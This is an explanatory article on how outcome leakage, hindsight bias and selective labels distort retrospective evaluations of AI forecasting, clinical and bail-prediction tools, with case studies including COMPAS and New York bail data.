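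The same thing happens in reverse with questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline. Suppose a site asked 100 questions in 2023 about whether various wars would begin before 2036, and six of those wars have begun by 2026. The other 94 questions are still open, so a replay in 2026 contains only the six, all with the answer yes. A tool that gave each of them a 95% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0025, although it would be a poor guide to the original 100. The tool can benefit without reasoning about the date of the test, because a developer who tunes it on such questions may teach it to favour yes.

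Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another dataset, from 2025, the share was at least 10%. These shares are too small to account for most of a system's score, but they could affect a comparison between two systems with close scores. Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could check every possible answer by the time of the test. Under that rule, the question about the Queen would have to wait until 2026.

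Writing questions from later news causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly overspecific, though they call this a subjective judgement.

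They also ran a more objective test, training a small language model from 2021 to answer the dataset's questions from their wording alone, without any news. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, its accuracy was as high as 80%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting sites, where guessing gets 50%, it reached only 55% and 59%. The model could hardly have had information about the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

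News also leaves out things that a forecaster might reasonably have asked about. If a company closes early in 2025, few journalists will write about its revenue that autumn, so a test built from news would probably lack a question about it. In 2024 that question would have been sensible, and the answer of zero would have been surprising.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid these biases by using calendars and news from before the decision date to find events that were still pending. They set thresholds for economic statistics by applying a fixed rule to earlier values. Their first set of 287 questions doesn't fully avoid the biases. For some topics, the question-writing programs searched the open web, which gave them access to outcomes. Deadlines also ran up to 184 days from 1 July 2026, but every question in the set had resolved by 17 September, so any question with a later deadline must have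 resolved early, which is the same problem as with the Queen.

### Published training cutoffs

Choosing cases from after a model's training cutoff rules out memorised outcomes only if the published cutoff is right. Companies publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but don't guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. Some training data, such as users' ratings of answers, may be newer than the main collection of text.

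Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. But in October the White House was already planning a meeting, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date. The example shows that a model's denial is poor evidence of what information it has, but doesn't establish that the official cutoff was wrong.

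The instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can also leak information from after the model's cutoff. According to Paleka and colleagues, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned the American presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

They recommend leaving a few months between the training cutoff and the first case, or using only cases from after the model's release. Neither is easy with current models. Wang and colleagues gave search tools to eight models, and the providers of five don't state a training cutoff. Seven of the eight were released after the decision date of 1 July 2026, so requiring cases to postdate the model's release would have excluded almost the whole study.

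Wang and colleagues instead tested the models without search. The best had a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. This makes it unlikely that any model had memorised most of the outcomes, but a few memorised outcomes would be hard to detect.

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not a reliable check either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their published cutoffs. Relative to human forecasts, four of the models still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points. If the published cutoffs are right, memorised outcomes can't explain this. They attribute it to legitimate knowledge, since a model knows more about the situation shortly after its training ends than about the situation months later. They conclude that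 backtests are still usable but need one defensible reference, and they recommend looking for a sudden change right at the cutoff or comparing the model with another whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved.

### Ways of rebuilding the past

The main argument for replaying past cases, which forecasters call backtesting, is speed. There is also some evidence that a careful replay ranks systems correctly. Chai and colleagues found that replay scores obtained with their page checker correlated strongly with scores on a live leaderboard. This supports using replays to choose between systems, but it doesn't show that the scores themselves are accurate.

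**Saving pages at prediction time.** FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, sends software agents to research each question while it is still open. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, the agents typically save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question. The company's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and the second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. Systems tested later search only these saved copies, so edits made to the pages after they were saved can't leak the outcome.

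Archiving pages this way requires a lot of storage and has to begin before anyone knows the answer. It can't be used to test a past period that nobody archived, and a better researcher can't find a page that the original agents missed. FutureSearch's search tool also used live Google results to order the saved pages, so the leak through rankings remained.

**Using a general archive.** Wang and colleagues avoid the need to plan ahead by searching about 20 million news pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had already saved. They rank the pages by matching words, using word statistics only from before the decision date. For GPT-6 Astra, the Brier score improved from about 0.21 without search to 0.18 with this archive. Adding checked pages from the live web brought it to 0.17, but the difference between the archive alone and the combination was not statistically clear for any of the models.

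A news archive can lack pages from companies and regulators, which may be why live web pages added most on questions about technology, health and culture. Checking those pages is fairly cheap, at about $1,200 for all of the study's runs together. In the runs that used only the live web, the checker withheld 16% of pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 checks with more computing effort, they found later information in only 14 pages that had passed. Both checks used the same model, though, so they could have missed the same information.

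**Replaying prediction markets.** *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. Its archive holds about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, each with an exact timestamp. The database returns nothing written after the decision time. Reddit archives are easier to freeze than web pages because the monthly copies do not change when someone later edits or deletes a post.

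Ye and colleagues tested nine open models on 216 markets. Access to Reddit improved the Brier score for eight of the models, and the best result went from 0.234 to 0.179. Reddit access did the most harm on entertainment questions, which were mostly about whether a given song would reach number one. Most songs don't, but the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that the song would.

The choice of markets undermines the main result. A program searched Reddit for evidence about each market and kept only those with strong evidence for the side that later won. The researchers meant this to test whether Reddit had covered the event, but it also excludes markets where the evidence on Reddit strongly favored the losing side. This is bound to make Reddit look more useful than it would be to a live forecaster, who can't select questions by their outcomes. To find out whether Reddit helps, the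 researchers would have to select markets by how much people discussed them, regardless of which side the evidence favored. The models were also small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how well current models would do.

**Asking live questions.** If a tool forecasts events that haven't happened, there is no outcome to leak. But the evaluator has to wait weeks or months for results, and scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions differ. A system can also do well by copying the current prediction-market price, so Wang and colleagues block prediction-market sites.

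Luck also affects live tests, and adding more questions from the same period may not remove it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 that forecasts American politics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A system that assumed one winner would have roughly an even chance of beating a careful forecaster who allowed for both. Evaluators therefore need to test systems over several separate periods before they can trust a ranking.

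### Closed medical and court files

Hospital and court files are mostly not on the web, so search leaks are less of a concern for these cases. Case selection works the same way as for forecasting questions, and every possible answer must likewise be checkable.

The 71-year-old woman from the first section arrives on Monday and goes home on Saturday. If a researcher copies the records of all patients who have left the hospital by Friday night, hers will be missing, and every patient in the copy who arrived that Monday will have left or died within four days. If the tool has to predict who will stay at least five days, the arrival date alone reveals the answer for those patients. The researcher should instead choose patients by arrival date and wait until all of them have had time to stay five days.

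A court tool that predicts re-arrest within two years has the same problem. One year after a group of defendants is released, the answer is final only for those who have already been re-arrested. If an evaluator keeps only these people, every label is yes. Labeling everyone else no would make some labels wrong, because some of those people will be re-arrested in the second year. A fair sample includes everyone released during a chosen period that ended at least two years ago. Even then, outcomes are still missing for defendants whom the judge detained.

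Cases can also enter a test because of what a doctor or court concluded later. If a researcher selects only patients with a final diagnosis of appendicitis, a tool that always suggests appendicitis will be right every time, because the sample leaves out people who arrived with the same pain and had something else. Likewise, a collection of judgments leaves out disputes that settled, although a lawyer deciding whether to sue doesn't know whether theirs will settle.

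An evaluator can check whether the choice of cases leaks later information by asking whether a clerk could have picked the test cases at the time of the decision. The Boston emergency study fails this check at triage because its sample consisted of admitted patients, and a clerk at triage could not yet have known who would be admitted.

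## Labels shaped by what happened afterwards

Even if the test cases could have been picked at the time of the decision, their labels usually come later. A physician reads the finished chart, a coder assigns a diagnosis, or a program applies a definition to the complete record. All of them use information that the decision-maker lacked, some of which exists only because of what the decision-maker did.

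### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. Hindsight bias is seeing an event as more foreseeable after learning its outcome. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was false for three of the groups. Students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons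 of this kind, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Some of this increase could be reasonable. A person who knows of four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkas, should raise their estimate of a Gurka victory after hearing of a third Gurka win. Fischhoff addressed this objection in a second experiment by asking 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than did students who hadn't been told it. In a third experiment, students tried to guess the answers of people who hadn't been told the outcome, and overestimated the probability those people gave it by 8.7 points.

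The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats. Someone reviewing a patient's chart could do the same, picking out the abnormal reading that pointed to what later happened and overlooking the others.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment, which is the most relevant to people who grade old cases, with 890 participants. One of the failures, a 2025 study, found that the original has low replicability. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

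The evidence on outcome bias is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to go ahead. On average, the students rated that decision 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias.

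Raters might infer something about what a doctor knew from a patient's death, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, although the result gave them no information about his reasoning. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people online and again found outcome bias.

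Knowing the outcome can also sway experts' judgments of care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which patients had suffered harm under anaesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Making a temporary injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. A permanent injury may be weak evidence of a mistake that the case summary left out, but that could hardly justify a shift of about 30 points.

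### Grading an AI aid with the outcome in view

These experiments matter for replays because evaluators often ask clinicians to read old charts and judge whether a tool's advice was good. Suppose 100 patients have records at 14:30 identical to that of the 71-year-old woman from the first section, and ten of them develop sepsis. A tool will alert for all 100 or for none. If a 10% risk is enough to justify a quick check by a doctor, all 100 alerts are good advice. A reviewer who has read to the end of each chart may well approve of the alerts for the ten patients who developed sepsis and call the other 90 unnecessary.

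When reviewers compare the tool's advice with the doctor's decision, outcome bias can favour the tool. Suppose a doctor sends home a patient with chest pain, the patient dies, and the tool recommends admission when someone later runs it on the file. The death counts against the doctor's decision, but no bad outcome counts against the tool's advice, because nobody knows how the patient would have fared in hospital. A set of malpractice files will contain many cases like this one and few in which a patient went home and recovered.

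The graders in the Boston emergency study knew each patient's final diagnosis, which did little harm because they only had to decide whether that diagnosis was on a list. Knowing the outcome would be riskier for graders of treatment advice, because whether advice was right depends on what someone could have known when it was given.

Language models used in place of human reviewers are also influenced by known outcomes. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to assess the same emergency treatment with two different outcomes. The models rated it inappropriate 85% of the time if the patient later died and 0% of the time if the patient recovered. Across the ten biases tested, the effects were generally larger than earlier research had found in clinicians.

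Both models are long out of date, but newer designs have not obviously fixed this. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared 2,507 physicians with step-by-step reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. One model reduced six of ten biases, but hindsight bias was among those that persisted across models. In these scenarios the models judged a doctor's treatment, so their bias may be larger or smaller when they grade another AI system's advice.

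A study of a related bias suggests that warnings may not help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that when language models saw the score an answer had received earlier, it affected the score they gave. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them. This is thin evidence, but an evaluator who leaves the outcome in the chart and tells the grader to ignore it is relying on an instruction that hardly helped Fischhoff's students.

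### Labels that the first decision helped to make

A label can be wrong even if no reviewer is biased, because the original decision often determines who gets tested. Verification bias, a medical form of the selective labels problem, arises when only suspicious cases receive the definitive test.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who are short of breath, 100 have a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors scan the 300 patients who worry them and find 80 of the clots. The other 20 clots are among the 700 patients they send home without a scan. A tool flags 240 of the scanned patients, including 72 of the 80 with clots. It also flags 60 of the unscanned patients, including 4 of the 20 with clots.

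| | Truth | Scored on scanned patients only | Unscanned patients counted as clot-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with clots whom the tool flags | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Patients without clots whom the tool leaves alone | 75% | 24% | 75% |

Scoring the tool only on scanned patients makes it look better than it is at finding clots and far worse than it is at recognizing healthy patients. Counting all the unscanned patients as healthy fixes the second problem, but it also counts as false alarms the four clots that the doctors missed and the tool caught. Those four patients are the best argument for having the tool. To credit the tool for them, the hospital would have to scan a random sample of the patients doctors saw no reason to scan, or follow all patients for long enough to discover missed clots. An archive contains this information only if the hospital collected it at the time.

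Incorporation bias arises when the test under evaluation, or one of its inputs, is part of the diagnosis it is scored against. The autism screening models whose inputs determined the label were an extreme case. The problem is milder for sepsis tools that take doctors' orders as inputs when those orders are also part of the label. One example is a label based on Sepsis-3, a common definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in a score for organ failure. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and given antibiotics within a set time of each other.

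The label can also come too late for the decision the tool is meant to support. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues turned eight real sepsis cases into written vignettes and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8). A tool that predicts this onset four hours in advance would score well in a retrospective evaluation, but its alert would come three hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

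Some datasets move the label earlier, but perhaps not far enough. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) uses records from a 2019 public competition. The organisers determined the time of sepsis onset afterwards, using a rule similar to Sepsis-3, and marked patients as positive from six hours before it. If the survey's average held for those patients, a tool that raised its alert at the first positive hour would still be an hour late.

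The survey is an imperfect guide to the right time. It covered only eight patients, and all of them had sepsis, so it can't show how many patients without sepsis the clinicians would have treated just as early. Prescribing antibiotics on paper also has no side effects, and clinicians who suspected the survey was about sepsis may have prescribed sooner than they would on a ward. But the gap is large enough that a developer should check when doctors would want the alert before choosing an onset time as the target.

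Courts have a similar problem because they want to predict who will commit an offence, but their records show arrests and convictions. Suppose 100 people are released in each of two districts and 40 in each commit a new offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 20 of the 40, but arrest only 10 in the second. A tool that gave everyone a 40% risk would match the true rate of offending but look much too pessimistic when checked against arrest records. A tool that gave 20% in the first district and 10% in the second would look perfectly calibrated, although it would understate offending in both districts and show a difference between them that doesn't exist.

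Using convictions instead of arrests as the label removes some arrests of innocent people. But convictions depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts as well as police, miss more real offences, and take longer to collect. Neither label can show how many offences went undetected, so a replay on court data measures how well a tool predicts contact with the justice system.

### The follow-up error in the COMPAS data

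The most famous replay in criminal justice used re-arrest as its label and miscounted the re-arrests. It tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up their later arrests up to the end of March 2016. They concluded that the score was biased against black defendants, which its maker, Northpointe, disputed. ProPublica's data became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

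Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the screening dates of people in ProPublica's two-year file. The file should have excluded anyone screened after 1 April 2014, because they could not have two years of follow-up. It included 998 such people, and police had re-arrested all of them. ProPublica had kept anyone who was observed for two years or who reoffended within two years, so a defendant screened in October 2014 stayed in the file only if they were arrested again.

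This is the selection error from the previous section, but here it affected only the most recent part of the sample. Barenstein corrected it by removing all 998.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Share re-arrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Re-arrests among people with a medium or high score | 61% | 52% |
| No re-arrest among people with a low score | 69% | 76% |
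| Medium or high scores among people not re-arrested | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Low scores among people re-arrested | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The extra cases distorted the first two percentages below the overall rate because both depend on how common re-arrest is. The last two did not change. One uses only people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The other could have changed, but the 998 people removed had almost the same scores as the remaining people with a new arrest (62% medium or high, against 63%). The AUC also hardly changed.

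ProPublica's central finding is also the same in both versions of the file. Among people with no new arrest, 44.8% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. The correction doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether that comparison is the right test of fairness.

The error matters more to anyone who would use the score as a probability. Someone who relied on the faulty file would have told judges that 61% of defendants with a medium or high score are re-arrested, when the figure was 52%. Northpointe used the file in its rebuttal without noticing the problem, and so did criminal justice researchers in a second critique. Barenstein thinks the error may have limited practical importance, since the company probably didn't make the same mistake when it built the score. But an evaluator who reported only the AUC would have seen no sign of the error.

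### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

The most direct remedy for hindsight and outcome bias is to keep the outcome from the people who write the labels. A case commentary on PSNet, the patient safety site of a US health agency, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient read chest X-rays differently from those who don't. It recommends withholding the outcome and having an independent panel assess the process of care in a structured way. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advises staff reviewing a case to consider what was known at the time of a decision before commenting on it.

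Using a panel of reviewers does not replace hiding the outcome from them. Averaging several opinions reduces disagreement that comes from individual quirks, but in the study by Caplan and colleagues, knowing the outcome tended to shift the anaesthesiologists' ratings in the same direction. Ten reviewers who all know that the patient suffered permanent harm may therefore agree more firmly on a harsh rating.

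To hide the outcome, an evaluator can cut each record at the time of the decision and give reviewers only the earlier part. Reviewers may still guess the outcome if they know the cases come from a file of complaints or deaths, so the set should include ordinary cases that began similarly. The evaluator also has to cut the record mechanically, because a summary of the early findings by someone who knows the diagnosis can reveal it through the choice of facts.

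Adding a single fact chosen in hindsight can make a case much easier to solve. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested language models on 33 clinical cases in which evidence arrived step by step. At five points, the researchers added either the fact that ranked as most important in hindsight or a control fact from the same case. The models were right in 39% to 49% of cases with the important fact and in 3% to 9% with the control. The second-ranked fact raised accuracy to between 24% and 39%. The effect would probably be smaller in an average chart, because the models rarely solved these cases otherwise and the control facts were not matched for how informative they were. Someone writing a case summary could still cause it unintentionally by leaving out the dozen findings that had looked equally important at the time.

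Another remedy is to score the tool against several labels and see whether the result depends on the choice. Wong and colleagues did this for version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, using the sepsis criteria and then the first orders for antibiotics, lactate and a culture, separately and combined. The AUCs for these labels differed by no more than 0.03 within each of the four health systems. The lead time was less stable, with the median alert for correctly flagged patients coming 7.1 hours before the first of the doctors' orders at Michigan and 1.4 hours before it at Emory.

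Similar scores across labels show that no single odd definition produced the result, but all the labels could still share an error, such as counting patients with unsuspected sepsis as negatives.

### When the outcome belongs in the label

Hiding the outcome can also make a label worse. If a patient has abdominal pain on Monday and a surgeon removes an inflamed appendix on Tuesday, the operation is the best evidence of what was wrong on Monday. A reviewer who sees only Monday's notes would have to guess the diagnosis, and the tool would be scored against that guess. The Boston researchers were therefore right to base each final diagnosis on the whole record.

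Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can also be evidence about the decision. If a reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that warning signs were present. Old charts never record everything a doctor saw, so a bad outcome gives reviewers a reason to look harder for those signs in the chart. But the roulette experiment shows that people also rate a decision lower after a bad result when they already have all the relevant information.

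Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict by using separate labels to score predictions and advice. To score the tool's prediction for the 71-year-old woman, one reviewer can read everything up to Saturday and decide whether she had sepsis on Monday. To score its advice, a second reviewer can read only what was on file at 14:30 and decide whether a doctor should have ordered a blood culture then. This second label would be the same even if she had turned out to have flu.

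Outcomes also become better evidence as cases accumulate. If a tool estimates a patient's risk of death at 1% and recommends sending them home, one death shows little, because some patients with a 1% risk will die. But if 12 of 100 such patients die, the estimate was almost certainly wrong, and an evaluator who hid the deaths would miss the error.

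## Natural experiments in the courts

When a judge jails a defendant, the file can't show whether that person would have come to court if released. Another judge might have released the same person, and in many courts chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. If two judges receive similar groups of people and one releases 90% while the other releases 70%, the lenient judge's files contain outcomes for the kind of people the stricter judge jails. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance assigns defendants to judges much as a randomised trial would, although nobody planned one.

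### The contraction method

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this idea into a test of algorithms in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They called the method contraction because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group.

Suppose judges A and B each receive 100 defendants by chance. A releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. B releases 70, of whom 10 fail. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

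1. Take the most lenient judge, A, and leave the ten people A jailed in jail.
2. Have the algorithm rank A's 90 released defendants by risk, using only what was on file at the hearing.
3. Let it "detain" the riskiest of them, one at a time, until 70 remain, which is B's release rate.
4. Count the failures among those 70 and compare them with B's.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 18 |
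| Judge B | 70 | 10 |
| Judge A, with the algorithm detaining 20 more | 70 | 7 |

In this example, 11 of the 20 people the algorithm detained had failed to appear, so seven failures remain. B also detained 20 more people than A but had only eight fewer failures.

Contraction doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because it only makes the algorithm harsher than judge A. The comparison is also fair to judge B. If B noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, such as a relative's promise to bring the defendant back, B's low number of failures already reflects the benefit.

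However, the seven failures result from combining judge A's decisions with the algorithm's. A may have jailed the ten people because of things A saw in court. Suppose all ten would have failed to appear, and the algorithm alone would have released five of them. To keep 30 people in jail, it would have had to detain five more of the remaining 70. If one of those five was among the seven who failed to appear, the algorithm alone would have had 11 failures, one more than B. The method is most informative when the algorithm would have jailed nearly everyone the lenient judge jailed.

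The comparison also needs many cases. With 100 defendants per judge, a difference between seven and ten failures could easily be luck. Each judge would need about 660 defendants for a difference between 7% and 10% to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A judge with few cases may also look lenient only because those cases happened to be easy.

### The New York bail simulation

Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three colleagues published the best-known application in 2018. Their data covered 758,027 New York City bail decisions from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Their model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

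The model predicted failure to appear, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so readers can easily mistake its headline results for findings about new offences.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges may have had good reasons to release people who looked risky on paper, so these figures alone don't prove that they were wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore sorted judges into five groups by leniency and used contraction, starting from the most lenient group. If stricter judges had chosen whom else to detain by predicted risk, they could have prevented as many failures to appear as they did with 48.2% as many additional detentions. With the same number of additional detentions, they could have achieved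 a 75.8% larger reduction in failures.

The study is better known for a second simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. The algorithm cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%, from 26% of defendants to about 15%, without more failures. These results are weaker evidence than the contraction results, because the algorithm releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the judges knew nothing useful beyond the file.

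"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports two checks on the assumption that jailed defendants were no riskier than released defendants with similar records. The first reran the simulation with jailed defendants made riskier than their records suggested, and the algorithm kept an advantage over the judges. The second trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the case file. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual habits but leaves out the judge's response to anything seen only in the courtroom. If judges were making good use of what they saw there, their actual decisions should have been better than the model's predictions of them, but the predictions did better. This suggests that judges' departures from their habits were, on average, closer to noise than to insight, although information missing from the file could still have helped in particular cases.

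A judge may also care about more than missed hearings. She may worry less about a defendant charged with shoplifting who is likely to skip court than about one who is slightly less likely to skip court but might hurt a witness. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm's rule would also have reduced re-arrests, including those for violent crimes. The algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results make it harder to attribute the judges' apparent mistakes to those goals, but the researchers could check only goals they could measure in the data. For example, a judge who released a defendant because she was the only carer for her children would still look like a bad predictor.

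### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction can't evaluate a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimate what the misconduct rate would be if all defendants were released. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because cases reach judges by chance, the misconduct rate among this judge's defendants would be close to the rate for the whole population. If no such judge exists, they plot each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

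For example, suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 24%, 27% and 30% of those released. A straight line through these rates reaches 33% at full release. The judges who release 90% already account for 27 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, so the line implies that six of the last ten people would commit misconduct. Without the line, an evaluator would know only that the rate at full release lies between 27% and 37%. The extrapolation matters less when some judges release nearly everyone, because fewer outcomes are unknown.

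Arnold and colleagues used this to measure discrimination, which they define as a difference in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For a detained defendant nobody observes that potential, but the definition needs only averages. Let μ be the share of a racial group who would commit misconduct if everyone were released, and ρ the share whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. Among people who would commit misconduct, the share the algorithm would release is

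ρ / μ

and among people who would not, it is

(share recommended for release − ρ) / (1 − μ)

Both μ and ρ come from linear extrapolation across judges. The data covered 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges, and misconduct meant either missing court or being arrested again. The estimates of μ were 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants, and those of ρ were 0.226 and 0.213. Dividing ρ by μ shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so a fairness test limited to that group could have missed the disparity.

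The gap averaged 7.9 percentage points across both kinds of defendant, although the algorithm did not use race as an input. The overall gap in recommended release rates was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct potential explain only about a quarter of it. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk score, gave a gap of 6.7 points.

Correcting for missing outcomes changed the estimate of discrimination very little. When Arnold and colleagues measured discrimination only among released defendants, as an ordinary replay would, the estimate was 1.2 points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They conclude that the bias from missing outcomes could have had little effect in New York. But the finding covers one measure in a city where judges released 73% of defendants, so it doesn't establish that missing outcomes are harmless where judges jail most people, or for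 other measures such as the failure rate. Errors in arrest records also affect the estimates.

The same approach can test the judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning unequal treatment of people with equal misconduct potential. The approach can also improve an algorithm. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trace the algorithm's discrimination to inputs that differ systematically between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Removing those differences eliminated the measured discrimination, and correcting for the missing outcomes made the predictions more accurate. Fairness did not require less accurate predictions in this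 case, provided that the judge assignments were as random as the method requires.

### Could a judge's decisions be reasonable after all?

When an algorithm outperforms judges on average, the judges may have had different aims. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives conditions under which researchers can tell a mistaken prediction from a different preference or better information, and derives a statistical test.

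Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 older defendants, and six fail to appear in court. A more lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, and nine fail to appear. If everyone in such a group were released, between nine and 19 would fail to appear, because anywhere from none to all of the ten people the lenient judge jailed might have failed. Subtracting the six failures among the people the strict judge released leaves between three and 13 among the 40 jailed, or at most 33%. The strict judge also releases 50 of 100 younger defendants, and 20 of them (40%) fail to appear, a higher rate than the jailed older defendants could have had.

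This judge has released people with an average risk of 40% while jailing others whose average risk was at most 33%. Private information can't justify this, because a judge who used it well and applied one standard would jail people above some level of risk and release those below it. The jailed group could not then have the lower average risk. Using a different standard for each group could justify it, for instance if the judge thinks jail does more damage to young people. The test therefore works only if the researcher can name some recorded characteristics that affect risk but not the judge's goals.

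Rambachan applied the test to the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, as reported in Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure does not measure how much better an algorithm would do. Rambachan also stresses that replacing judges would not necessarily be an improvement, since that depends on the goals of the justice system.

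### When all the experts agree

All of these methods require judges to disagree. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, even lenient judges' files contain no record of how such defendants behave after release. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the experts' shared decision as the label in such cases, so their method complements contraction.

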